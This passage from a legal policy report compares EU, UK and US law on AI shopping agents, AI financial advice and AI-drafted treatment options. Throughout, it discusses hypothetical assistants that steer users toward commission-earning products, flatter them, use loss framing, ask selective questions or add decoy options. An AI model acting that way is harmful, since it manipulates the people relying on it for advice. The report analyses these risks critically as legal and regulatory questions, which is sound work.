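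The rule's effect on a retailer's own assistant, which Article 26 also covers, is less clear. The retailer profits from every sale. If that counts as a conflict of interest, its assistant could never buy without confirmation, so the third level would be meaningless for it. If it does not, the assistant could choose the tracker with the highest profit margin and order it without confirmation. Parliament and the Council could settle this by defining "conflict of interest" more precisely.

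The three levels are also a list of options that a company could slant, for example by calling the third "effortless shopping" and the first "manual mode". Article 29 of the proposal bans conduct, including interface design, that undermines the digital fairness rules, so it might prevent the worst slanting.

The US has no comparable federal law. In August, the Ninth Circuit ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops on users' behalf. The William Fry lawyers report that the court treated the user who directs the agent as the person who accesses Amazon's systems. They see a similar premise in the DFA proposal, that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer. But the ruling was about computer access and did not require the agent to be loyal to the user.

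Senator Mark Warner's bill, S. 5051, would let people appoint registered AI agents to act for them on large platforms, on the same terms they would have themselves, according to the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that the agents would have to operate like fiduciaries, which is a stricter standard than disclosing a commission and asking for approval. The bill is not law, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not address when an agent's purchase legally binds the user.

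## What must an AI that gives financial advice do?

The operator of an AI that gives regulated financial advice must learn enough about each customer to recommend something suitable, and must not put its own earnings ahead of the customer's interests. It must usually explain the recommendation too. These duties deal with slanted framing better than general consumer law does, because they concern what is good for the individual customer rather than what an average one would do. But they bind only advisers and other financial firms. The UK's regulator does not treat general chatbots as either, and their status in the EU and the US is unsettled, although some of what they write fits the legal definitions of advice.

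### The EU's personal recommendation

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines investment advice as giving personal recommendations about financial instruments, such as shares and funds. Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which contains the detailed rules, explains what makes a recommendation personal:

- It recommends a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular instrument.
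- It addresses someone as an actual or potential investor, and does not go only to the general public.
- The advisor presents it as suitable for that person, or bases it on their circumstances.

B is a fund, so a recommendation to buy it can be investment advice. A is probably an ordinary savings account, which is not a financial instrument. "B has the highest expected gain of the three" compares the products without recommending one to anybody. "You won't need this money for years, so buy B" meets every part of the test for investment advice.

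The last condition contains an "or", so an assistant can meet it through wording alone. If it writes "B is right for you", it has presented B as suitable, even if it asked the saver nothing. Warm, personal wording can therefore turn information into regulated advice. The regulation's preamble states that a recommendation sent over the internet can be personal, so using a chat window does not exempt the assistant.

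The developer of a general assistant can argue more convincingly that its business is selling a tool for answering questions of every kind. A company needs authorisation if it provides investment services as a regular occupation or business, on a professional basis. But these services do not have to be its main business, and a popular chatbot answers questions about funds every day. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, left open whether such developers need authorisation when it warned investors in March 2025 that public AI tools may be unregulated and need not act in their best interests. The warning does not permit developers to recommend funds without a licence.

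### Guidance, targeted support and advice in the UK

UK law distinguishes three levels of help, including guidance and regulated advice. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), an inquiry for the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes guidance as providing information or narrowing down options, and regulated advice as making personal recommendations based on someone's circumstances. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional regulated advice, partly because it is expensive.

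Since 6 April 2026, authorised firms with the right permission have also been able to offer "targeted support" for pensions and investments. Freshfields' *FCA unveils near final rules for targeted support* explains that a firm identifies a group of consumers with shared needs, designs a ready-made suggestion for the group, and tells customers what the service can't do. The firm judges whether the suggestion suits the group, but CMS's *Targeted support* notes that the firm must not make the suggestion if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, that it may not suit the individual, for example because of something the customer has volunteered.

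A bank might suggest a fund like B to a group of customers it defines as holding more cash than they need and having no plans for it. But customers can tell a chat assistant things that a web form doesn't ask about. If the saver mentions a house deposit, the bank can no longer suggest B, even if no employee reads the message, because the bank ought to know what a customer has told its own assistant. The more customers tell the assistant, the harder it is for the bank to rely on a suggestion designed for a group.

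The FCA said in its March 2026 report on the limits of its remit that people using general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or Claude "aren't receiving regulated advice". They cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service or claim from the industry's compensation scheme. The FCA added that a model deployed specifically to give financial advice probably does need authorisation. On this view, if a bank's advice tool and a general chatbot sent the saver the same sentence, only the bank's would count as regulated advice.

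The FCA set out the statutory test for investment advice in informal advice to a software company, published as DRCF's *FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI* (2025). Advice meets the test if it is given to an investor or potential investor and concerns the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Firms that the FCA has already authorised for other business generally need permission to advise only if they make personal recommendations. An unauthorised chatbot developer does not get that concession, so the definition of advice is wider for it than for an authorised bank.

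The same document quotes FCA guidance on software that generates signals to buy, sell or hold particular investments. These signals are generally advice from whoever is responsible for the software, unless users control the settings and inputs so closely that the signals are really their own. A saver who tells a chatbot to rank ten funds by a formula might have that much control, but one who asks "Where should I put €10,000 for a year?" leaves the choice to the model.

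*Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) argues that the FCA's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. The FCA's best answer is probably that a firm must carry on the activity "by way of business", which could exclude a company that does not set out to advise on investments. That answer is weaker once the company earns commission on B. Mills expects referral fees and paid placement to make the boundary harder to draw, and warns that they may become established before oversight adapts. He also thinks continuous, adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice (Insurance Journal, 2026).

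In July 2026 Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models within three to six months. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA is incorporating six of his seven recommendations into its existing work. But Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, told Professional Adviser in October that the regulator would not advocate a change in the law. In late November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

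For general chatbots, the FCA has focused on what users understand. In its survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated (FCA, *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*). In October the FCA's Jessica Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The saver could learn from such a disclaimer that no ombudsman will hear a complaint, but not that the answer leans towards B.

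### The US definition and a newsletter

In the US, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The advice can be direct or "through publications or writings", and need not be personal. The Act excludes banks, brokers whose advice is only incidental to their trading business and who charge no extra fee for it, and publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation".

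The leading case on the publisher's exclusion is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. Lowe kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular securities, and the SEC sued to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. The majority held that the exclusion covered his newsletters because they offered impersonal commentary, did not promote securities for someone else, and appeared on a regular schedule rather than in response to market events. The result would have been different if his dealings with subscribers had become "person-to-person relationships". Three justices would have decided the case on First Amendment grounds instead.

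A chatbot's answer to the saver resembles Lowe's newsletter only in that anybody can subscribe. The model writes the answer on request, for one reader, using what that reader has disclosed. If the operator earns commission on B, the answer also looks like promotion. The exclusion would suit fund ratings that are the same for every user, but it is a poor fit for advice like "you can afford a bad year, so buy B".

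A developer could still argue that it is not in the business of giving investment advice. SEC staff have long considered anyone who gives specific investment advice on more than rare, isolated occasions to be in that business, so this would be difficult to argue for a widely used chatbot. The SEC already treats software as capable of giving advice. Its 2017 staff guidance applies advisers' duties to robo-advisers, which choose portfolios by algorithm. Its examination priorities for 2026 include checking whether firms' automated tools produce advice that fits investors' profiles.

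The table applies the tests to three answers, assuming that the operator meets the business requirements.

| What the assistant writes | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A fund can lose value, but a guaranteed account can't" | Information | Guidance | Information |
| "We suggest B for customers with spare cash and no plans for it" | Advice, if it implies that B suits this saver | Targeted support, if the firm has permission | Probably advice |
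| "You can afford a bad year, so buy B" | Investment advice | Regulated advice | Investment advice |

### Does B suit this saver?

Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires a firm that gives investment advice in the EU to obtain the information it needs to judge suitability. A recommended product must meet the client's objectives, including their tolerance of risk. The client must be able to bear the possible losses and have enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks. A firm that cannot get this information must not make a recommendation.

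B is unsuitable for a saver who needs the whole 10,000 for a house deposit next spring, because one year in five it would leave them 1,000 short. For a saver with another 50,000 in the bank, the same loss is less than 2% of their savings, so B may be suitable if they understand the risk and are willing to take it. C is unsuitable for both, because Article 54 requires the firm to consider whether an equivalent product could meet the client's needs, taking cost and complexity into account, and B does everything C does for a lower fee. The rule stops the firm from recommending C, but not from listing it beside B as a decoy.

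Under Article 54, a firm's responsibility for assessing suitability "shall not be reduced" when it gives advice through an automated or semi-automated system. In its May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, ESMA told firms that their management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, and that firms should test their tools' results thoroughly. It also drew attention to staff who use chatbots such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge. As under consumer law, a bank remains responsible for what its assistant recommends even if the assistant uses another company's model.

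Suitability depends on the saver's answers, which an assistant can slant through its questions. "Would you accept some risk for a likely 600?" is likely to get a different answer from "Could you still buy the house if you had 9,000 next spring?" Article 54 requires firms to take reasonable steps to make sure the information they collect is reliable, including by asking questions that clients are likely to understand and that accurately capture their objectives. An assistant that asks about growth but never about losses does not meet that requirement. The shopping simulation described earlier showed that such selective questions can be enough to steer a recommendation.

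The duty also covers flattery better than general consumer law does. If a saver writes "I'm sick of earning 4%, talk me into B", it is hard to call an enthusiastic reply misleading under general consumer law. An adviser still has to find out whether the saver can afford the loss, and must not recommend B if they can't.

A suitability rule gives less protection to the saver with 50,000 in other savings. Both A and B may be reasonable choices for that person, and the rule does not determine which one the AI should recommend. An operator could recommend B to every such customer because it earns commission on B, and each recommendation might pass the suitability test on its own.

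### Who gains from the recommendation?

The three jurisdictions differ most over what the operator may earn from its advice.

| Who advises the saver to buy B | May it keep commission on B? |
|---|---|
| EU firm that calls its advice independent | No |
| Other EU advice firm | Yes, if it discloses the commission, and the commission improves the service and does not impair the firm's duty to the client |
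| UK firm giving a personal recommendation | Generally no |
| UK firm giving targeted support | Generally no, though there is an exception for some referrals |
| US investment adviser | Yes, with full disclosure and the client's informed consent |
| US broker | Yes, if it discloses the conflict and does not put its own interest first |

The UK ban on commission makes the saver's original problem much less likely, because an authorised firm that cannot take commission on B has less reason to tell its assistant to promote it. The firm may still prefer its own funds to a rival's. The ban does not apply to a general assistant that the FCA regards as outside its remit. Mills reports complaints from regulated firms that unregulated platforms can offer more personal help than they can, without the same obligations.

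US investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, meaning they must act with care and loyalty in their clients' interest. According to the SEC's 2019 interpretation, the duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. The duty of loyalty forbids advisers from putting their own interests ahead of the client's and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser whose AI assistant writes "choosing A means giving up a likely 600" would have to show that this is good advice for that client, not just that it is true.

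Most US brokers are instead subject to Regulation Best Interest, which has applied since June 2020 whenever they recommend a securities transaction to a retail customer. A recommendation is broadly a call to action that could reasonably influence the customer to trade, and a message tailored to the individual is more likely to count as one. A plain table of options A, B and C would probably not qualify, but the same table followed by "most people in your position choose B" might.

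The broker must understand the product's risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. This includes considering reasonably available alternatives. A broker that offers both B and C could hardly justify recommending C. If it also offers a safe product like A, it should consider A before recommending B to someone saving for a house. It does not have to search the whole market, so it could miss a better product sold elsewhere.

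Regulation Best Interest also has a gap when the adviser is a machine. It requires firms to mitigate conflicts that give an individual employee or representative an incentive to put someone else's interest ahead of the customer's. This is the rule that deals most directly with sales incentives, but it covers people, and a chatbot receives no bonus. An instruction in the chatbot's system prompt can still have the same effect as a bonus, and in every conversation at once. For conflicts at the level of the firm, the specific rule generally lets the firm choose between disclosing and eliminating them. The general ban on putting the firm's interest first still applies, so a broker could not lawfully tell its assistant to sell B regardless of the customer.

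### Explaining the choice

An EU firm that gives investment advice to a retail client must provide a suitability report before the transaction. The report must explain how the recommendation fits the client's objectives and circumstances, including the length of the investment, the client's attitude to risk and their capacity for loss. For the saver with other savings, it could say something like "B could cost you 1,000, which you told us you can afford, and you preferred a higher expected return to a guaranteed one". Saying only that "B has an 80% chance of a gain" would not meet the requirement. If the assistant cannot truthfully say that the saver reported being able to afford the loss and preferred the higher expected return, the recommendation is probably wrong.

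Article 16d of the Consumer Rights Directive applies more widely, because it covers distance sales of financial services whether or not the seller gives advice. It took effect alongside Article 16e in June 2026. Before the contract, the trader must explain the product's essential features and the specific effects it may have on the consumer, so that the consumer can judge whether it fits their needs and financial situation. If the trader uses online tools, the consumer can ask to deal with a human instead. The directive's preamble lists chatbots and robo-advice as examples.

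For the saver, the specific effect of B might be "in a bad year you would have 9,000 when you come to pay the deposit". That goes beyond general product information because it connects the loss to the reason for saving. Where other EU laws have their own rules on explaining a particular financial service, those rules apply instead of the article, so it may matter more for A than for investment advice about B. Its right to a human is also limited, because the saver has to know that something is wrong before asking for one, and a human who is paid to sell B may repeat what the assistant wrote. Like Article 16e, the article may not cover a service that only compares products.

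The UK's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale, requires authorised firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. That includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. One example of bad faith in the FCA's guidance is exploiting customers' emotions or behavioural biases to create demand for a product. Firms must also communicate in a way that supports informed decisions, test important communications where appropriate, and monitor the results.

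This is the UK rule best suited to the sentence "choosing A means giving up a likely 600" when it appears after all the figures. The FCA could ask the bank why it chose those words and what happened to the customers who read them, without having to identify a false belief or decide how an average consumer would react. If the bank had found that the sentence made nervous savers switch to B, and kept it for that reason, the bank would struggle to show good faith.

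A comprehension test alone would miss the effect of the framing. If the bank shows the answer to a sample of savers and asks how much they could lose and how often, those who have read the table can answer "1,000, one year in five", and the sentence passes. To detect the effect, the bank would have to show the sentence to a random half of the sample and compare how many in each half choose B. It should also check whether the savers who switched could afford a loss. EconoTimes reports that the FCA's recent examples of AI practice address testing results across customer groups, although they add no new requirements.

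Mills finds the Consumer Duty straightforward to apply where AI compares options and a person decides, as in the saver's case. But he expects that as conversations become more personal and changeable, firms will find it harder to prove that customers understand them. A bank cannot test every sentence its assistant might write, but it can sample real conversations and test the system prompt and model that produce them. The Duty does not let customers sue for damages, so a saver would normally complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman. The Duty also doesn't create a fiduciary relationship where none existed.

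### The rule the SEC withdrew

On 26 July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have dealt directly with conflicts in advisers' and brokers' software. It covered any "covered technology", meaning an algorithm, model or similar method that optimises for, predicts, guides, forecasts or directs investors' investment-related behaviour or outcomes. A firm that used one to communicate with investors would have had to take three steps:

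1. Evaluate the technology, including by testing it, to find any way in which it took the firm's interests into account.
2. Determine whether this put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's.
3. If so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

Under the proposal, a broker that had told its assistant to favour B for the commission would have had to remove or counteract the instruction, not just disclose the conflict. It would also have had to check for the same bias in a model trained on the firm's past sales. The proposal covered information and design as well as recommendations, so it would still have applied if the firm had called the favourable paragraph about B "educational". It probably would not have covered a model that praised B only because it had learned to agree with customers, since that model would not have been taking the firm's interests into account.

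The SEC voted three to two to put the proposal out for consultation. Critics in the industry argued that the definition was broad enough to include spreadsheets and simple calculators, that the cost would make firms give up useful tools, and that fiduciary duty and Regulation Best Interest already covered the real problems. Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against it, objected that it abandoned the principle that informed investors can decide for themselves.

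The first objection is strong, because a retirement calculator needs less scrutiny than a system that learns which wording persuades people to buy a fund. Peirce's objection looks weaker after the e-book trial, in which disclosure had little effect. Informed investors can make their own decisions, but disclosure does not always inform them. A narrower rule could have exempted calculators and covered only systems that adapt their messages to individual investors.

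The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, together with 13 others, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to regulate in this area. Existing duties still apply to AI used by advisers and brokers, but firms have no specific obligation to check their models for conflicts of this kind.

### Should every AI advisor owe loyalty?

Some lawyers would extend duties of loyalty beyond licensed advisers. In 2016 Jack Balkin argued that online companies that collect personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties comparable to those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later proposed a duty of loyalty that would stop companies from using data and design against the people who trust them. Senator Mark Warner's bill would apply a similar idea to registered AI agents.

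The argument for a duty of loyalty fits AI advisors well, because people tell them about their income, plans and fears, and many users think the answers are already regulated. The duty would also deal with the hardest sentence in the saver's case without proof that it deceived or distorted, since the operator would have to justify choosing those words for that saver. It would cover fitness trackers and novels as well as funds, so an assistant's obligations would not change with the subject.

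Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection in 2019. They argued that a company cannot be loyal to its users while its business depends on selling access to them, and that calling it a fiduciary may protect that business from stricter regulation. Their objection applies directly to a general assistant that earns commission on B. The UK's ban on commission for regulated advice would do more for the saver than a vague promise of loyalty, because it removes the conflict and is easy to check.

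An assistant also needs a duty of care, which means asking the right questions and getting the facts right. Loyalty alone is not enough to decide what to recommend. Even an assistant that sincerely wants to help cannot choose between A and B until it knows about the house deposit. Without a duty of care, an assistant could agree with everything the saver writes and still appear loyal.

A loyal assistant could still use framing. Telling the saver with the house deposit that "B could leave you 1,000 short next spring" is a loss frame, and it is good advice because it concerns the loss that matters most to that person. Under a duty of loyalty, the test would be whose purpose the frame serves, which is often easier to establish than whether the frame is neutral.

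Applying the duty to every assistant would go too far. Customers expect a shop's assistant to promote the shop's goods, and a shop can't realistically be expected to recommend competitors whenever they charge less. In the US, a broad duty might also face a First Amendment challenge, particularly if it covered advice from an assistant with no stake in the sale. A more practical rule would apply only to operators that invite users to rely on their assistants for personal recommendations. These operators would have to ask for the facts a recommendation depends on and keep sellers' payments from influencing it. A shop could avoid the duty by plainly presenting its assistant as a salesperson, but not if it advertised the assistant as "your personal guide".

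Mills suggests a different remedy, a public-interest AI service to help people with their finances. It would earn no commission on B, and it could give the saver an independent answer to compare with the bank's. It would still need to be designed competently, and it would help only the people who used it.

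## What must a patient be told when AI presents treatment options?

A doctor who recommends a treatment must tell the patient about its material risks and the reasonable alternatives, and remains responsible for this when AI writes the explanation. The law is strict about leaving out an important risk, but it gives patients much less protection against accurate figures presented in slanted wording. UK law also leaves the list of options largely to medical judgment, so it may be easier for an AI to steer patients by shortening the list than by hiding a risk. People who ask a consumer chatbot about treatment probably have no informed-consent claim against its operator, because the duty falls on whoever provides the treatment.

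### What a reasonable patient would want to know

The leading US case is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). In 1959 the surgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain. About 1% of such operations lead to paralysis, but Canterbury said Spence never mentioned this risk. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". A day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs.

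The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a jury should decide whether Spence should have disclosed the risk. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding about the treatment in the patient's circumstances, as far as the doctor knows or should know them. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. Spence thought a warning might deter patients from surgery they needed. The court did not accept this as a reason to withhold the warning, because the decision belongs to the patient.

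The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes and is just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Staff can usually free the baby, and a trapped cord causes cerebral palsy or death in fewer than 0.1% of these emergencies. Montgomery told her obstetrician that she was worried about the baby's size, but the obstetrician did not mention shoulder dystocia, believing that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, he went short of oxygen for 12 minutes, and he has cerebral palsy.

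The lower courts had focused on the tiny risk of a grave injury and found no breach of duty. The Supreme Court focused on the 9–10% risk of the emergency itself, which is frightening and dangerous for the mother too, and held that the obstetrician should have disclosed that risk. Both figures were accurate, so the case depended on which one the patient needed. An AI that wrote only "the risk of cerebral palsy or death is tiny" would repeat the obstetrician's mistake.

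Under *Montgomery*, a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would attach significance to it. This depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and what alternatives are available, so no fixed percentage can settle it. A 1% risk to the voice, for example, matters more to a singer than to most people. If the patient has told the hospital's AI assistant that they are a singer, the hospital will struggle to argue that nobody should have known. The explanation must also be comprehensible. The UK Supreme Court warned doctors against "bombarding the patient with technical information", and language models can produce a great deal of it.

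### Who decides which options are reasonable?

Eight years later, in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court gave doctors more control over which alternatives they discuss with patients. A man had gone into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with him because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after he went home. The court held that a doctor may leave out a treatment if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment, even if other responsible doctors would have offered it. It rejected his family's argument that a court should decide for itself which alternatives were reasonable.

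Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* quotes the court's example of a doctor who narrows ten possible treatments to four without being negligent. The doctor must describe all four, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) points out that mentioning only the doctor's preferred treatment is not enough. Guildhall Chambers' *Back to the drawing board for patient autonomy* (2023) adds that a decision to leave out an option must withstand logical analysis.

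If an AI's draft omits a treatment option, a UK court will therefore ask what responsible doctors think of that option. If the draft includes the option but omits a risk, the court will ask what the patient would want to know. The first test is easier for a hospital to pass. But *McCulloch* protects a doctor who has exercised clinical judgment, and a doctor who never considered an option because the software omitted it has not done so. The hospital could reply that it only matters whether responsible doctors would have omitted it too. *McCulloch* does not deal with this situation, though its repeated references to the doctor's own judgment favour the patient.

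About half of US states go further and let professional practice also determine which risks doctors must disclose. New York's statute, for example, requires the information that a reasonable practitioner would have disclosed in similar circumstances. The D.C. Circuit rejected that approach partly because it doubted that doctors had a shared custom about what to tell patients. If thousands of doctors send patients explanations drafted by the same few AI models, what those explanations usually include may become the shared custom by which courts judge those doctors.

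Germany's Civil Code, which has contained rules on informed consent since 2013, is more specific. Doctors must point out alternatives when several customary and equally indicated treatments involve significantly different burdens, risks or chances of recovery. Someone trained to carry out the treatment must explain it orally. Written material can only supplement that explanation, so an AI can draft a leaflet but cannot replace the conversation. If the patient sues, the doctor has to prove that the conversation took place.

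### Ninety live or ten die

In the best-known study of framing in medicine, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. The respondents were 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Some read how many people live and others how many die.

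| Out of 100 people | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Live through treatment (die) | 90 (10) | 100 (0) |
| Alive after one year (dead) | 68 (32) | 77 (23) |
| Alive after five years (dead) | 34 (66) | 22 (78) |

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later reported that 18% of respondents in the study chose radiotherapy after reading the survival figures and 44% after reading the mortality figures. Radiotherapy's main advantage is that nobody dies during treatment, and cutting deaths from ten to none per 100 patients impresses people more than raising the number of survivors from 90 to 100. The effect was no smaller among physicians, so a doctor who checks an AI's draft may have the same bias as the patient.

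The respondents were imagining an illness they did not have, but McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978), in *Fallacy of the five-year survival in lung cancer*, had interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. These patients were very reluctant to risk immediate death, and for several of them radiotherapy appeared to be the better choice despite its lower five-year survival. A draft that gives only five-year figures leaves out the risk of immediate death, which these patients cared about most.

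Later research suggests that giving both versions helps. In a 2002 experiment by Katrina Armstrong and colleagues, people who saw survival and mortality curves together understood them better than people who saw only mortality curves. However, in a 2011 review of 35 studies, Elie Akl and colleagues found that framing had little consistent effect on behaviour. A companion review found stronger evidence that people think a treatment is more effective when they read its relative benefit than when they read its absolute benefit.

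The lung cancer figures show how large that difference can be. Surgery raises the chance of being alive after five years from 22% to 34%. This can be described as a 55% higher chance of survival, a 15% lower risk of death (66% instead of 78%), or 12 more survivors in every 100 patients. An AI designed to promote surgery would use the first description because it makes the benefit sound largest.

UK professional guidance addresses this more directly than the case law. Since 2020, the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, has required them to give clear, accurate and up-to-date information about the benefits and harms of each option, including doing nothing. Doctors should usually mention any risk of serious harm, however unlikely. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England, recommends giving absolute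 risks, using the same denominator throughout, and framing outcomes both positively and negatively. An AI could easily follow these instructions if its developer put them in the system prompt. Neither body regulates developers, but a court may treat their guidance as evidence of what a competent doctor would do.

### A lung cancer patient and an AI draft

A hospital's AI assistant drafts a page of options for a patient with operable lung cancer, and the doctor passes it on unchanged. The table assumes the 1982 survival figures, although treatment has improved since then. It also assumes that the doctor explains nothing further, except that in Germany the doctor reads the page aloud.

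| What the draft contains | UK | New York | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery's five-year survival, but not the deaths during treatment | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Surgery only | Breach, unless responsible doctors would leave radiotherapy out | Breach if a reasonable practitioner would have mentioned radiotherapy | Breach if both treatments are customary and equally indicated |
| Both treatments, with all the survival figures and no mortality figures | Probably enough | Probably enough | Probably enough |
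| Both treatments, plus a decoy | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

A one in ten chance of dying from the operation is material on any test. The law is much less certain on whether a draft that states "90 people in 100 live through surgery" adequately discloses that risk. The patient can work out that ten die, so the doctor has arguably disclosed it. The patient's best argument comes from *Montgomery*, where the court described the doctor's role as a dialogue that should leave the patient understanding the risks. If this patient had said "I'm terrified of dying on the table", a page that never mentioned death would not adequately address that fear.

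The decoy could be an older form of the operation, with the same survival and a longer recovery. It would make the newer operation look better without making radiotherapy look worse. Under *McCulloch*, a doctor may remove it as unreasonable, and the court observed that information about unreasonable options could impair good decisions. But the court was explaining why doctors need not list such options, and it did not forbid doctors from listing them.

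A patient who proves a breach must also show that it caused harm, meaning that the undisclosed risk materialised and that proper disclosure would have changed the patient's decision. In *Montgomery* the second point was easy to prove because the obstetrician herself testified that Montgomery would have asked for a caesarean if told of the risk. The D.C. Circuit preferred to ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because hindsight affects patients' own testimony.

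Evidence about framing would probably not meet this test on its own. When the options were described in terms of survival, 82 people in 100 chose surgery. If describing them in terms of mortality would have led 26 of those 82 to choose radiotherapy instead, the chance that any one of them would have switched is about a third, and civil courts require more than a half. A patient would need personal evidence, such as a record of telling the assistant that surviving the next few months mattered most.

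### When a clinician relies on the AI's list

The clinician or hospital treating the patient owes the duty to inform, regardless of who or what wrote the options. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, concluded in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court went further in *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), in which a surgeon's assistant had answered some of a patient's questions before brain surgery. The court held that the surgeon could not delegate the duty to inform the patient. The state legislature relaxed that rule in 2021 for qualified practitioners, a category that does not include chatbots.

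US medical device law gives developers a reason to keep the clinician in charge of decisions. Software that supports those decisions can fall outside the definition of a device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law also limits the kinds of data such software may use, which rules out software that analyses scans. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, dated 29 January 2026, that replaced a version issued on 6 January. The table sets out the guidance's position on lists, assuming that the software meets the other conditions.

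| What the software produces | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| A list of options for a clinician, ranked or unranked | Not a device |
| One recommendation for a clinician, when only one option is clinically appropriate | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| One recommendation for a clinician, when several options are appropriate | A device |
| Recommendations for a patient | A device |

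The second row is new. Frier Levitt, a US law firm, explains that the FDA previously expected a list of options, and that critics said this forced developers to build artificial choices into their tools. A developer who needed a second option to avoid regulation had a reason to add one that no doctor would pick, and that option could easily have acted as a decoy. The new policy removes that reason but makes it more tempting to shorten the list. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". A developer could decide that radiotherapy is inappropriate for operable lung cancer and recommend only surgery. That would be wrong for the patient in the example, because both treatments are reasonable.

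Software that always ranks surgery first can stay outside the FDA's device rules, and the FDA's guidance doesn't address whether outcomes are worded as gains or losses. The guidance recommends that the software explain its method, identify missing information and describe the evidence behind a recommendation. The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Because this bias grows when time is short, the FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device. Even for a routine recommendation, a doctor with six minutes per patient may not review the basis carefully.

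Payment can influence decision support just as it influences shopping advice. In 2020 Practice Fusion, a US supplier of electronic health records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle allegations including that it took money from an opioid manufacturer to design alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. Patients had no sign that a drug company had helped to shape their doctor's recommendation.

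### When the patient asks a chatbot alone

The duty to inform arises when someone proposes to treat a patient, and a chatbot that compares surgery with radiotherapy does not offer to perform either. This is so although the D.C. Circuit based the duty on the trust that patients place in their physicians, and many users trust chatbots in a similar way. *Montgomery* extends to other healthcare providers, but a general AI company would be hard to describe as one. A user harmed by bad advice would more likely sue for negligence or a defective product, or rely on consumer law.

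Device regulation may fill part of the gap. Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health-Focused Version of Consumer LLMs* (2026) describes ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload medical records, and Claude for Healthcare, both launched in January 2026. OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health as a product that does not diagnose. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* calls this a plausible attempt to avoid the definition of a medical device, but notes that a manufacturer's claims about intended use are not enough to escape regulation.

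The FDA's guidance treats software that gives patients treatment recommendations as a device, but the agency does not enforce the rules against some low-risk products. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. The agency proposes to judge risk by how strongly the software directs its user towards an action and how serious a wrong answer would be. By that measure, telling a patient to have surgery is riskier than showing a table of survival figures. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper leaves open which AI functions are devices, and that formal guidance may be years away. In September MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

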